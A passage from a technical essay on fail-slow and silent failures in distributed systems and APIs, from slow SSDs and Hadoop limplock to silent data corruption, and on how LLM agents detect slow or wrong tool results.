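Later studies at Alibaba, the Chinese cloud provider, measured what Gunawi and colleagues could not. *NVMe SSD Failures in the Field* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) analysed records from more than half a million NVMe SSDs, a very fast type, and more than four million hard disks, covering three hours every evening for four months. The researchers classed a drive as fail-slow if its typical delay was far above that of other drives in its cluster and if, for at least five minutes, it took at least twice as long as the other drives in its machine. They excluded drives that were slow because of heavy traffic.

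By this standard, 1.41 per cent of the SSDs and 0.20 per cent of the hard disks were fail-slow. If the slow spell had to last an hour, the shares fell to 0.52 and 0.01 per cent. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Perseus*, used a different method and found 304 cases among 248,000 drives in ten months, about 0.12 per cent. The rate therefore depends on how slow a drive must be, and for how long, to count as fail-slow. Even a few slow drives can matter, since isolating the 304 could cut by 48 per cent the delay that only one request in 10,000 exceeds, measured per machine.

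The 2022 study also found almost no correlation between fail-slow faults and SMART, the health data that drives collect about themselves. How the drives were used mattered far more. In one group of drives of the same model, with similar age and wear, 39 per cent of those that buffered temporary data were fail-slow, against 0.02 per cent of those in block storage, which provides virtual disks. Lu and colleagues suggested that heavy traffic has lasting effects on a drive, though a similar pattern would appear if the study had not fully filtered out drives that were slow only because they were busy.

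Slow drives rarely went on to fail completely. Only 10 of 4,584 (0.22 per cent) needed replacing within about five months, compared with 0.57 per cent of other drives. An operator who waits for a slow drive to stop working may therefore wait a long time, although Huang and colleagues described gray failure as a common stage on the way to an outage.

### Should a device report the errors it has repaired?

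Gunawi and colleagues mainly advised masking errors silently only while they are rare. They suggested that vendors make a device raise an explicit error when its error rate rises far above normal. Many devices already count their corrections, but operators rarely monitor the counts. The researchers conceded that such error signals might be a long way off, because vendors often hide internal statistics. For example, most newer SSDs no longer report how much extra writing they do internally, because some customers were upset when they found out. The researchers also hoped that vendors would provide data on each device's speed.

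Gottscho, Sharma and colleagues found in *Measuring the Impact of Memory Errors on Application Performance* that the mechanisms that manage and report corrected memory errors can themselves severely reduce performance. One alternative is to report a device only when its errors exceed a limit. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019) describes software that flags a server for repair after more than 100 corrected memory errors in a week. About 46 per cent of the servers with errors met this condition.

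A limit on the number of errors can miss faults that slow a system. In one of Gunawi and colleagues' reports, a batch of bad drives stayed below the limit, but their retries and repairs slowed the whole system, and the problem went unnoticed for a month. A limit on the time spent on repairs might have caught it.

The researchers recommended that operators diagnose faults while the system is running, monitor every component, including cables and fans, and compare the results across the whole system. They also recommended measuring speed from the client's side. One group has its clients record response times and raises an alarm only when a response takes about 10,000 times longer than normal (100 to 200 seconds instead of 10 to 20 milliseconds). The limit is so high because users who get too many false alarms start to ignore real ones. The group found that servers with slow hardware often reached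 this limit within minutes or hours, as requests piled up.

The researchers wanted software designers to test their systems by slowing down each kind of hardware, and to stop software from silently working around slow parts. They also discussed converting slow faults into fail-stop faults by shutting down the slow device, since most services cope well with a component that stops. One institution did this by shutting down any machine whose temperature or voltage came too close to its limits, because it preferred a stopped machine to a slow one.

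A faulty detector for slow hardware could shut down healthy devices, and copying data off removed devices puts load on the rest, as in the Azure storage cascade. In one deployment, some machines ran 10 to 20 per cent slow, but removing them would have reduced availability and risked losing data. Shutting down a slow machine also does nothing about a neighbour that is taking its power.

As a compromise, Alibaba's engineers erase a drive's data and put it back into service the first time it proves fail-slow. The second time, they overwrite the whole drive with zeros and reformat it, and the third time, they remove it. Alibaba had only just introduced this policy when Lu and colleagues published their study in 2022, and had too few cases to judge whether it worked.

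## What happens to software, or an agent, that waits on a slow part?

A program that asks a slow device for data usually waits for it, holding threads, memory and locks that other work needs. In 2013 Thanh Do and colleagues introduced the word "limplock" for a system that runs extremely slowly because of one slow part and cannot switch to its healthy parts. They slowed disks and network cards by factors of 10, 100 and 1,000 in five open-source systems, and also crashed machines for comparison. The systems mostly coped with the crashes, but Do's 2014 dissertation, *Towards Reliable Cloud Systems*, which includes this work, reported that 15 of the 22 operations tested could end in limplock when the hardware was slow.

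### One slow network card among thirty machines

The worst collapse was in Hadoop, which splits a large job into tasks and runs them on many machines. Map tasks each process a piece of the input and store the result on their own machine's disk. Reduce tasks fetch those results over the network and combine them. To handle lagging tasks, Hadoop starts a backup copy of any task that falls far behind. As Luu explains in *Slowlock*, a task qualifies for a backup once it has run for a minute and its progress score, from 0 to 1, is more than 0.2 below its category's average.

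When the researchers slowed the network card of one machine, the map tasks there ran normally because they mostly used the local disk. But every reduce task had to fetch data through the slow card, and reduce tasks that normally took 40 seconds took 1,200. Because they all slowed down together, none fell behind the average, so Hadoop started no backups. Backup reduce tasks would not have helped, since they would have fetched data from the same machine. Hadoop needed to rerun the map tasks on another machine.

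In a test with 30 machines and a workload from Facebook, one slow network card cut the cluster's output over a little more than four hours from about 172 jobs an hour to almost one. Stuck tasks gradually filled the healthy machines too, as in the 100-machine cluster that Gunawi and colleagues described. Suminto, Stuardo and colleagues (2017) reported the same kind of collapse and concluded that a machine with a degraded network is worse than a dead one.

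Do's dissertation separates limplock into three levels, according to how far the slowness spreads.

| Level | What becomes slow | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Work that uses the slow part | The HDFS file system sends data in packets of 64 kilobytes and gives up on a machine only after 60 seconds without a reply, so a link that carries just over 1 kilobyte a second never reaches the limit |
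| Node | Other work on the same machine | Writes to a slow disk occupy all ten threads of the main HDFS server, and reads that need only its memory become 233 times slower |
| Cluster | Work on all or most machines | One slow network card fills Hadoop's machines with stuck tasks |

A retry doesn't always avoid the slow part. HDFS, for example, could choose the same slow machine again. A short test could also miss the problem. In ZooKeeper, the leading server sends each update to its followers but needs replies from only a majority, so one slow follower did no visible harm in a test of about 30 seconds. In a longer test, the updates waiting to go to that follower filled the leader's memory, and after about 100 seconds the cluster slowed from 90 requests a second to 3. The leader eventually crashed, but its replacement managed only 13 requests a second because it still had to send the slow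 follower a large backlog.

The Cassandra database held up much better, with at most about a twofold slowdown in the tests. Luu attributes this partly to its design, which separates types of operation so that one can continue when another is stuck. Luu also says such faults seem to be rare. Of the 424 hardware failures in a related study of about 3,000 failures in four systems, 14 were cases of degraded performance.

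### How small changes alter the damage

The limplock experiments mostly tested severe slowdowns, and hardware and software have since changed. In *One-Size-Fits-None*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested milder faults in six current systems: Cassandra, HDFS, the HBase and CockroachDB databases, the message service Kafka, and etcd, which stores settings that other systems rely on. They ran each system on three to six machines, let it reach a steady speed and then slowed one machine. The faults were network delays of 0.1 milliseconds to 1 second, file-system delays of 1 millisecond to 1 second, and packet loss of 1 to 70 per cent. They ran each experiment 50 times and measured how far throughput, the number of requests completed per second, fell below normal. They also checked their main findings on clusters of 10 and 20 machines.

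A 1-millisecond network delay cut the throughput of Cassandra, HBase and Kafka by more than a quarter. CockroachDB and etcd didn't lose that much until the delay reached about 100 milliseconds. In etcd, the effect of a 10-millisecond delay varied widely with the machines and the workload.

| etcd with a 10-millisecond network delay at one machine | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| One processor core per machine | 7% |
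| Two cores | 26% |
| Five cores | 72% |
| Clients only write | 15% |
| Half reads, half writes | 18% |
| Clients only read | 85% |

The fault slowed faster machines proportionally more because their requests took less time to begin with. With one core, a request took about 74 milliseconds, so adding 10 made little difference. With five cores, it took about 10 milliseconds, so the fault doubled it.

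Most of the systems also had what Lu and colleagues call a danger zone, a small range of severity over which throughput loss rises from 10 to 50 per cent. For Cassandra under a write-only workload, the zone ran from a delay of 0.1 to 1 millisecond. An operator who wanted a warning before throughput fell steeply would have to measure delays of a fraction of a millisecond.

A more severe fault sometimes did less harm. Like ZooKeeper, etcd has a leading server, and the others elect a new one if its heartbeats stop. When 10 per cent of the leader's packets were lost, enough heartbeats still got through for it to remain leader, and it slowed the whole system. At 70 per cent loss, the heartbeats failed, the other servers elected a new leader, and throughput recovered within seconds. In CockroachDB, a file-system delay of 10 milliseconds reduced throughput by 48 per cent, while a delay of 1 second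 reduced it by 44 per cent.

A slow follower in etcd was often worse than a slow leader. Packet loss on the follower cut throughput by 45 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for packet loss on the leader, although losing one of three machines entirely should reduce it by at most a third. The cause was the client software that spreads requests over the servers, which stays connected to a server as long as it answers a simple ping. A mildly slow follower still answers, so it keeps receiving requests. The other servers can detect that it is slow, but the client software doesn't receive this information. This is another case of differential observability, but here the servers had better evidence than the clients.

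### Why a fixed threshold fails in both directions

All six systems used fixed time limits to detect slowness. HBase, for example, counts a write to its log as slow if it takes more than 100 milliseconds. It moves the log to other machines after more than 100 slow writes in a minute, or a single write of more than 10 seconds. When Lu and colleagues injected a 1-second delay for a minute, throughput fell by more than 98 per cent. HBase recorded only 32 slow writes and took no action, because each write took so long that it could not complete enough of them to reach the limit.

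Lower limits cause the opposite error. With a warning at 1 millisecond and action at 10, HBase reacted to so much ordinary variation that the cluster failed. The researchers spent 540 machine-hours searching 7,776 combinations of HBase's settings for the best response to a 100-millisecond delay. The best combination reduced the loss from 98 per cent to 27 per cent. But when they changed the workload, the cluster failed at least once in 11 of 18 settings, and in the worst setting it failed in 35 of 50 runs.

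Setting the limit from the system's own measurements instead can flag healthy requests. If the limit is the 99th percentile of response times, the time that 99 requests in 100 stay within, then by definition one healthy request in 100 exceeds it. A service that handles 1,000 requests a second would flag ten every second with nothing wrong, and a busier period would push more requests over the limit without a fault.

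A 99th percentile can also hide a serious fault, because a slow system completes few requests and so contributes few measurements. Lu and colleagues found this in a 100-second test in which one machine was slow for 90 seconds. The 10 normal seconds produced about 300,000 measurements and the 90 slow seconds about 900. The slow requests made up only 0.3 per cent of the total, so the 99th percentile, which ignores the slowest 1 per cent, still looked normal.

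The researchers' tool, ADR, also uses a 99th percentile, but recalculates it from recent measurements and combines it with how often the operation completes. If operations take longer and complete less often, ADR treats this as a slow fault. If they take longer but complete more often, ADR treats this as a growth in workload and restarts its measurements. With a 100-millisecond delay in HBase, ADR cut the throughput loss from 97 per cent to 32 per cent. The best fixed limits cut it to 37 per cent, but the researchers had chosen those limits knowing which delays they would inject. ADR did not help workloads that only read data, because it monitored only operations involved in writing. It can also misclassify a fault that begins just as the workload changes.

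Better statistical methods may not work outside the setting they were designed for. Perseus, the method that found slow drives at Alibaba, learns how a drive's delay normally relates to its traffic. Lu and colleagues adapted it to HBase, where it missed even a 1-second delay. A slow drive can keep handling moderate traffic, but HBase traffic collapses as soon as delays rise, so delay and traffic normally have a quite different relationship there.

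### Locks, time limits and the tests that miss them

Slow hardware can also trigger bugs that would otherwise stay hidden. *Understanding and Detecting Fail-Slow Hardware Failure Bugs in Cloud Systems* (Dong, Hua and colleagues, 2025) examined 48 real failures of this kind in ZooKeeper, HDFS, HBase, Cassandra and Hadoop MapReduce. More than half made a server's service unavailable, and about a fifth were silent, for example by leaving copies of the data inconsistent. Almost 94 per cent of the failures had one of three causes: operations that block indefinitely, faulty internal checks, and data races, in which the result depends on which of two threads reaches the data first.

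Two kinds of code were especially vulnerable. The first holds a lock while it reads or writes. A lock lets only one thread at a time use a piece of data, and the thread normally releases it within a fraction of a second. If the disk or network is slow, every other thread that needs the data has to wait too. The second has a time limit, so a slow operation can trigger the program's error handling even though nothing has stopped.

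Dong and colleagues describe a case much like Lou and colleagues', in which a slow network card left ZooKeeper's leading server stuck holding a lock while its heartbeats still went out on time. If the card had slowed the heartbeats too, the other servers would have elected a new leader and the service would have recovered.

Tests often miss such cases because they slow or stop a whole machine, which delays the heartbeats too. Dong and colleagues built Sieve, a tool that searches a program's code for reads and writes inside locks or time limits and delays them individually. It found six previously unknown bugs in ZooKeeper, HDFS and Kafka, and developers had confirmed two of them.

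In the six systems that Lu and colleagues examined, developers tested slow-fault handling by pausing the program for longer than the limit and checking that the right code ran. A test for etcd, for example, pauses for 30 seconds to imitate a stalled disk. Such a test can show that the response works once triggered, but not that a real slow disk would trigger it.

### How long agents wait for their tools

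An agent also waits, because in the basic loop the model produces nothing more until the harness returns the tool's result. *SPORK* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2026) measured these waits on BrowseComp, a set of questions that an agent answers by searching and reading the web. The median tool call took 1.19 seconds, but about one in twenty took at least 70 seconds. Tools accounted for 37 per cent of the running time on BrowseComp and 19 per cent on GAIA, another set of questions that involves web searches. The figure for a third benchmark, 16 per cent, is a poor guide to real tools because the researchers simulated a minimum delay of 2 seconds.

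Other tools have different normal speeds. In *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?*, Bian, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that fetching and parsing a web page took a median of about 6 seconds in a sample of 30 tasks. Web access took up to 53.7 per cent of the agent's running time.

Waits as uneven as those on BrowseComp make a fault hard to recognise. If slow calls occur independently, an agent that makes 20 calls has a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^20) of waiting 70 seconds or more at least once. One such wait is therefore poor evidence that a tool has deteriorated. A rise in the typical wait over many calls would be better evidence, but a single agent's run may contain too few calls to show it.

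Bai and colleagues shorten the wait by having the model guess its next tool call early. The harness runs the guessed call while the model is still reasoning, and uses the result only if the model then makes exactly that call. On GAIA this reduced the 95th-percentile time per question from 131.9 to 108.1 seconds. Running the call during reasoning would also hide part of any slowdown in the tool, a form of fault masking.

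### What a model can know about elapsed time

A language model works from text and has no clock running between its calls, so it receives the same input whether a tool returns a result after 1 second or after 70, unless something in the text reveals how long the call took. The harness can add a time stamp or the duration to every result, and a model with access to a command shell can check the time before and after a call. Otherwise, a fail-slow tool can delay the person waiting for the answer, and the model has no way to detect the delay.

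Missing time stamps also affect decisions that aren't about the tool's speed. An agent that checks which seats are free and then waits ten minutes for a slow payment service should check the seats again before it books. But if the conversation has no time stamps, nothing in it shows that ten minutes have passed.

A duration on its own is also hard to interpret. Six seconds is typical for fetching a web page but would be alarming for a lookup that normally takes ten milliseconds. The harness would have to record how long each tool usually takes and report that alongside the latest duration. Like a cloud service, it would then need a threshold for what counts as slow, but it would have far fewer measurements to base it on.

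### Can a one-second delay cost 48 seconds?

A slow call might also affect later steps in software that uses several agents, because each agent waits for the one before it. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, tested this with 30 programming tasks. They ran each task five times without a fault, five with a 1-second delay in the first call to the language model, and five with a 1-second delay in a message between two agents. They then divided the extra running time by the injected delay to get the amplification. A value of 1 means that a 1-second delay made the whole run 1 second longer.

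| System | Delay in | Mean amplification | Median amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration with two agents | Model call | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Demonstration with two agents | Message between agents | 1.30 | 1.39 |
| ChatDev | Model call | 48.1 | 13.9 |
| ChatDev | Message between agents | 59.2 | 6.6 |

In ChatDev, several agents design, write and test a program through conversation. Seyedghorban and colleagues interpreted its high values as a small delay cascading through many later steps. But the injected fault is only a pause, which doesn't change the text that any agent reads. If the agents take turns, a 1-second pause should lengthen the run by about 1 second. The run could take much longer if the pause triggered a time limit and a retry, but the paper reports no such event.

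Ordinary variation is a plausible alternative explanation. A language model can give different answers to the same request, so one run of ChatDev may involve more or longer conversations than the next. The model service's speed also varies. When Bian and colleagues sent one model the same question every hour for five days, response times ranged from 6.5 to 449.9 seconds. A few very long runs could explain why the mean here is far above the median.

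A difference of 48 seconds between the two means could arise by chance if running times varied enough. If the 150 runs in each condition vary independently, the standard error of the difference is √(2/150), or about 0.115, times the standard deviation of a run. If runs of the same task had a standard deviation of about 200 seconds, the standard error would be 23 seconds, and chance alone would produce a difference of at least 48 seconds in either direction about one time in 25. That much variation is possible in a system that makes many model calls, but the paper gives neither the normal running times nor their spread.

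The high value for the delayed messages does not independently confirm the first result, because the researchers compared both with the same fault-free runs. If the model service happened to be fast during those runs, both amplifications would be too high. The medians well above 1 don't rule this out, because a service that was slower during the delayed runs would have lengthened most of them.

The data therefore do not show that the delay caused the extra 47 seconds. A simple control would be to run the fault-free condition twice and compare the two sets the same way. If the difference were also tens of seconds, the amplification would mostly be noise. Alternating runs with and without the delay would also help, as would trying delays of 1, 10 and 60 seconds to see whether the extra time grows with the delay.

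### What a timeout changes

A harness can set a timeout on each tool call and return an error when it expires, which turns a slow fault into an explicit failure. The model can then try another tool or tell the user what happened. In etcd, a similar change from slow to failed helped the service recover, because the other servers replaced the leader only when its heartbeats failed. CockroachDB makes this change deliberately by shutting down its own process if a single disk write takes more than 20 seconds.

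A timeout also cuts off calls that would have finished. With the BrowseComp figures, a limit of 70 seconds would end about one call in twenty, and some of those would have returned a good result a few seconds later. A limit of ten minutes would cut off fewer useful calls, but a stuck call would waste ten minutes. Even detectors that look only for crashes face this problem, because their timeouts have to allow for unpredictable delays in networks and processors, as Rovelli, Chuprikov and colleagues (2025) note in *FiDe*.

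A time limit's effect also depends on what it measures. A limit on the time between arrivals of data, like the 60 seconds in HDFS, never ends a call that delivers its data in a slow trickle. A limit on total time would end that call, but it can also end a large download that is going well.

Retrying immediately after a timeout may make the problem worse. *The Case for Limping-Hardware Tolerant Clouds* (Do and Gunawi, 2013) reviews bug reports in which clients flooded a slow server with retries. Many agents retrying the same slow tool could overload it in the same way. In other reports, a slow link delayed a server's heartbeats until the system wrongly declared it dead.

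A retry can also repeat an action that succeeded. A timeout shows only that no reply arrived in time, and the tool may have finished the work anyway. If the agent asked the tool to book a train seat, a second request could book another one. The agent can avoid this by looking up its existing bookings first, if the lookup returns current data.

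## How does a service return a wrong answer and report success?

A timeout catches a tool that never answers, but not one that answers promptly with wrong data. Web services report the outcome of each request with a status code. Code 200 means the request succeeded, but it does not show whether the content is right. The table lists six kinds of silent wrong result, with examples for the agent that books train journeys.

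| Kind of wrong result | Example |
|---|---|
| Ignored condition | The agent asks for trains after 18:00 and gets every train that day |
| False empty result | It asks for "sleeper" trains, a word the service doesn't use, and gets an empty list |
| Truncated page | It asks for all 120 trains and gets the first 50 |
| Stale copy | It gets last month's timetable |
| Corrupted value | It gets a fare of 0 instead of 156 |
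| Write that did not take effect | The service confirms a booking that it never stored |

In some of these cases the service has failed, and in others the agent's request did not fit the service.

### Software that breaks its own guarantees

Established software often fails in this way. In *Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems*, Lou, Jing and Huang (2022) examined cases in which a running system broke one of its guarantees without a crash, timeout or error. They randomly sampled 1,922 bug reports from nine widely used systems, including ZooKeeper, Cassandra and HDFS, and kept the 747 that described possible failures in live use, of which 268 were silent violations. The share ranged from 20 to 57 per cent across the systems, with an average of 39 per cent. The earlier study classed only 15 of 100 partial failures as silent, but the later one used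 a broader definition that included, for example, a cache that outgrew its configured limit.

The researchers then analysed 109 of the 268 failures in depth. In one, the message service Kafka lost some messages it had confirmed when a leading server became a follower and then leader again. Kafka guarantees that a minimum number of servers hold a copy of each message it confirms. The senders had received no error, so they had no reason to send the messages again.

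A service can also return a record it should have deleted, much like a stale copy. Programs can register with ZooKeeper by creating a record that ZooKeeper should delete when they disconnect. In one case, a program crashed but its record remained, so other programs that looked up the record kept trying to connect to the crashed program.

Some 87 per cent of the failures violated the documentation or the user's own settings. But the documented guarantees were often vague or incomplete, and developers wrote them for people to read rather than for software to check. Most of the broken guarantees (68 per cent) had existed since the system's first stable release.

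In 73 per cent of the cases, the system had a test that covered the broken guarantee. The tests missed the failures because they usually ran under one configuration, with one order of events and no machine failures. However, 41 per cent of the failures needed several kinds of condition at once. In one case, HDFS reported the wrong length for a file in an encrypted area. An existing test checked that length, and copying one line of set-up into it from another test would have exposed the bug.

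In 40 per cent of the cases, the system kept its guarantee at first and broke it later. For example, HDFS correctly spread the copies of some data over several racks, but after some machines failed, all the copies ended up in one rack. A test that checks the copies right after HDFS writes them would pass.

After a failure, developers tend to add a test for the bug that caused it, but a different bug can break the same guarantee. ZooKeeper's leftover records had at least four causes, including a race between two operations and a change to a server's clock. The clock bug had been in the code for six years before anyone found it.

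In the 34 cases where users described how they noticed the problem, the clue always came from outside the affected operation. About a third noticed errors in other requests, and the rest noticed oddities in logs, files or the speed of other tasks. One Cassandra user found deletion markers in the data even though nobody had deleted anything.

Of the nine systems, the database MongoDB had the lowest share of silent violations. It runs many internal checks in production, and a failed check crashes the program, which users can notice. The checks plausibly explain the low share, but nine systems are too few to show that they do.

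Lou and colleagues also built a tool, Oathkeeper, that infers general rules from the tests developers added after past failures. It detected six of seven failures that developers introduced 9 to 34 months after the ones it learned from, and reduced throughput by 1.27 per cent. *Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures* (Lou, Parikesit and colleagues, 2025) describes a later tool that detected 15 of 20 reproduced failures.

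### Processors that compute wrongly

Hardware can corrupt a result even when the software is correct. Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, traced one such case at Facebook, now Meta. Before decompressing a file, a program calculated its size and skipped the file if the size was zero. On one machine, the calculation sometimes returned 0 for files that contained data, so the program skipped them and they were missing from the database.

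The machine's logs were clean and its health monitoring showed no symptoms. Engineers eventually traced the fault to a single core, one of the processor's independent computing units. The core always returned 0 instead of 156 for 1.1 to the power of 53, rounded down. It also returned 0 for the power of 68 but was right for the powers of 52 and 78, so a quick test with a few numbers could have passed. To isolate the fault, the engineers reduced 430,000 lines of low-level code to 60.

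Facebook then tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of faulty processors, or roughly one machine in a thousand. Google withheld its exact rate but reported a similar one, "a few mercurial cores per several thousand machines", in a paper that DSHR's Blog's *Unreliability At Scale* (2021) quotes. "Mercurial" is Google's term for a core that occasionally computes wrongly. If one machine in a thousand is faulty, a job spread over 1,000 machines has a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of using at least one of them. Most jobs that do may still produce correct results, because a faulty core fails only on certain operations.

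*Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) describes how Google discovered that some of its processor cores computed wrong results. A correct change to a basic software library caused servers to use some rare instructions more often, and a few machines began to produce errors. One faulty core encrypted data wrongly but reversed its own mistake when decrypting it, so a test that did both on that core would have passed. Any other core would have decrypted the data into gibberish. In another case, a damaged database index made some queries return wrong results, depending on which copy of the database answered.

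Comparing results across processor cores can reveal such errors. *SiliFuzz* (2021) describes a system that does this with generated test programs on many machines, and reports four groups of defects in processors from two major manufacturers.

According to *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026), recent reports from Meta, Google and Alibaba confirm that both ordinary processors and AI accelerators still corrupt data in live use, despite extensive testing. The known rates may be too low. Existing tests seem to assume that a defect always produces the same wrong output from the same input, according to a Stanford and Google abstract in Semiconductor Engineering's *Detecting Defect-Induced Silent Data Corruptions in CPUs (Stanford, Google)*. The researchers found this assumption too restrictive, so such tests may miss a core that errs only some of the time.

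### A survey of 15 research APIs

A service can also return a wrong answer when all its hardware and software work as designed. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) reports tests of 15 public APIs (interfaces through which programs send requests to a service) that researchers use to search for genes, papers, species and the like. Each API received a query without a filter, the same query with the documented filter, and the same query with each of two or three plausible but wrong names for the filter. For example, a search for human genes in a US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) database should include "human[orgn]" in the search text. One of the wrong versions used a separate parameter, "organism=human".

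Five APIs rejected the wrong names with an error. The other ten returned code 200 and exactly the unfiltered count for at least one wrong name. The table lists six of them.

| Service | Correct count | Count with the misnamed filter | Times too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChEMBL (chemical compounds) | 4,225 | 2,921,148 | 691 |
| UniProtKB (proteins) | 666 | 55,460 | 83 |
| NCBI Gene | 1,567 | 37,885 | 24 |
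| Europe PMC (biomedical papers) | 15,436 | 291,095 | 19 |
| GBIF (species records) | 11,681 | 31,660 | 2.7 |
| iNaturalist (wildlife sightings) | 11,212 | 18,185 | 1.6 |

When a service ignores a filter, the size of the error depends on how much the filter should have removed. The ChEMBL filter matched only about one record in 700, so ignoring it made the count about 700 times too large. The error is harder to notice when the count is only 1.6 times too large.

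Dip and colleagues also asked for more records per page than each service allows, and six of the 14 APIs they could test returned fewer records without an error. When they used the right filter name but mistyped its value, such as a year or date, three APIs ignored the filter. On Europe PMC, this made counts 19 to 40 times too large.

Of the 15 APIs, 11 had at least one silent fault. One of them, ClinicalTrials.gov, rejected misnamed filters but silently shortened pages. Only OpenAlex, Crossref and openFDA handled all three mistakes openly. Semantic Scholar rejected misnamed filters, but a rate limit prevented the other tests.

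A shortened page is often the mildest of these faults because, if the service reports a total, the caller can compare it with the number of records received. The survey doesn't show how often callers make these mistakes, since the researchers made them on purpose.

### One misnamed filter, step by step

Suppose a laboratory's catalogue holds 400 tissue samples, of which 240 passed quality control, 100 come from tumours, and 60 meet both conditions. An agent has to count the tumour samples that passed. The filter for tumour samples is named "sample_type" in the documentation but "tissue_type" in the service.

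The agent requests the number of samples with "quality=pass" and "sample_type=tumour". The server applies the first filter but skips the second because it has no filter called "sample_type". It returns a count of 240, which is four times too large, with status code 200.

Reading the reply more carefully would not reveal the error, because a correct server would have returned exactly the same reply if 240 tumour samples really had passed. A check that receives only the reply must therefore either accept the wrong answer or reject the right one. An empty result is ambiguous in the same way, since it may mean that nothing matches or that the server did not understand the request.

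The agent needs information from outside the reply to detect the fault. It could ask for blood samples instead of tumour samples, and if the count is still 240, the filter probably did nothing. Dip and colleagues built automatic checks on this principle. An agent that already knew the catalogue held only 100 tumour samples could also reject 240 immediately.

If the service had returned the samples themselves, the agent could have looked for any that did not come from tumours. But an agent can't tell from the records alone whether others are missing, because every record returned may be correct even if a page was cut short or a stale copy lacked the newest samples.

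### Why a service accepts a request it does not understand

API designers can choose between strict handling, which rejects an unknown or invalid parameter, and lenient handling, which ignores it. One advantage of lenient handling is that a program written for a newer version of a service can still work with an older one. The drawback is that the service also ignores a misspelled parameter instead of rejecting it.

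In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied this failure in commercial APIs that agents might use. One service searches for people by job and company size. A correct query for vice-presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees used the values "vp" and "51,200" and returned 28,417 people. Replacing "vp" with "vice_president" returned 0. Writing the range as "51-200" returned 160,884, the same number as with no size filter. All these replies had HTTP status code 200, which indicates success.

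The researchers made such alterations systematically and scored 219 altered requests to services from 27 vendors. The results depended on whether the API's description stated a rule in its schema, the part that software can read and enforce, or only in prose for human readers. Excluding requests that the service interpreted correctly despite the alteration, all 111 that concerned a rule in the schema got an error, while 44 of the 61 that concerned a rule stated only in prose failed silently.

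This contrast is weaker evidence about the vendors than it seems. All the requests went through Monid, a gateway that connects callers to many services, and Monid raised 110 of the 111 errors before the request reached a vendor. The result therefore shows that a gateway can enforce rules it can read, but it doesn't show how the vendors would have handled the same requests directly. The researchers disclosed that they are affiliated with the company that runs Monid.

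The gateway also did not catch every mistake. When the researchers sent five services a parameter that the schema did not list, only one returned an error. The other four returned normal results.

Li and colleagues examined 2,501 public API descriptions, with 721,320 parameters, to find out how common such gaps are. About 85 per cent of the parameters had no rule that software could check. Many may not need one; a search box, for example, can accept any text. A better sign of trouble is that 40 per cent of the descriptions stated at least one rule only in prose.

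### Misuse or decay?

When a service ignores a misnamed filter, the fault is a mismatch between the request and the interface. The service has not deteriorated, since it would have given the same answer on its first day, and its operator has no broken part to replace. "Misuse" is therefore a fair term, although the caller may not be to blame. In the catalogue example, the agent followed incorrect documentation.

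Li and colleagues showed that language models can misuse a service when its description is unclear. They gave twelve models ordinary questions to answer with a people-search service. The description of its department filter included only one of the 18 accepted terms, "executive". In all 88 attempts, the models guessed a term that the service did not accept. When the researchers listed the accepted terms in the schema, this happened in 0 of 89 attempts.

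A caller can also send a valid request that doesn't match what the user asked for. The description of a car-search service gave the possible conditions as "used or new", although the service also accepted "cpo", for certified pre-owned. When asked to find certified pre-owned cars, the models chose "used" in all 23 attempts and got 21 plausible results. The service handled the request correctly, but the request was broader than the user's.

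Decay differs from misuse because the request is correct and used to work. Examples are the messages that Kafka lost, the ZooKeeper record that outlived its program, and a processor that wears out. Some faults are neither misuse nor decay. ZooKeeper's clock bug, for example, was in the software from the start but did no harm until a clock changed.

A caller can tell misuse from decay by saving a request with a known answer and resending it from time to time. If the answer was wrong from the beginning, the request or an old bug is at fault. If it was right and later became wrong, something has changed, though the service may not have broken. For example, if a service renames a filter and ignores the old name, programs that still use the old name start getting unfiltered results, while programs that use the new name get correct ones.

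Repeating a request immediately is a much weaker test. It can expose a fault if the second attempt reaches a server with fresher data or a working processor and returns a different answer. But a misnamed filter usually produces the same wrong count every time, so two matching answers are no evidence that the service applied the filter.

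## Does an agent fit the client's place in the gray-failure model?

An agent is a client of its tools in Huang and colleagues' broad sense of the word. But in their model, a fault is a gray failure only if some client notices it. The agent that used a misnamed filter received a count four times too large and had no reason to doubt it.

### Mapping the roles onto an agent

| Role | In a cloud | For an agent |
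|---|---|---|
| System | A storage service | The tool, such as the timetable service |
| Observer | Software that collects heartbeats | The tool's own report on the call, such as a status code |
| Client | A program that stores data | The model, which reads the result |
| Reactor | Software that restarts or reroutes | The harness or the model, which can retry, change tools or stop |

The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting language models to tools. Under its specification, *Tools* (2026), a result contains content for the model to read and a flag that marks errors, which serves as the observer's report. According to its developer guide, *Errors*, the tool's own code sets this flag, or the surrounding software sets it when the code throws an exception. A timetable tool that reads an outdated file without throwing an exception therefore reports success.

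A tool can also publish a schema that lists the fields and data types in its results, and the specification recommends that clients check results against it. In the specification's weather example, the schema requires a temperature, a description of conditions and a humidity. A result of 22.5 degrees, "partly cloudy" and 65 per cent passes whether it describes today's weather or last week's. *RITE* (2026), an evaluation of shopping agents, likewise treats output as a silent error when it fits the schema and raises no exception but is wrong.

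The observer and the reactor are harder to match to parts of an agent's setup than the client is, because in the original model both belong to the system. A status code covers only one call, and the operator of the timetable service may have other monitoring that the agent cannot inspect. The harness and the model are on the client's side, so they cannot repair the service, but they can act on their own judgment of it. An Azure customer who noticed a fault still had to wait for Azure to fix it, whereas an agent can often consult another source or tell the user.

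The boundary of the system is also unclear. A small program called a wrapper often sits between the model and the API and translates the model's request. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a tool collection called ToolUniverse, argues that a silent failure belongs to the whole chain of agent, wrapper, API and tool. The misnamed filter is an example.

### A third variable: whether the result is correct

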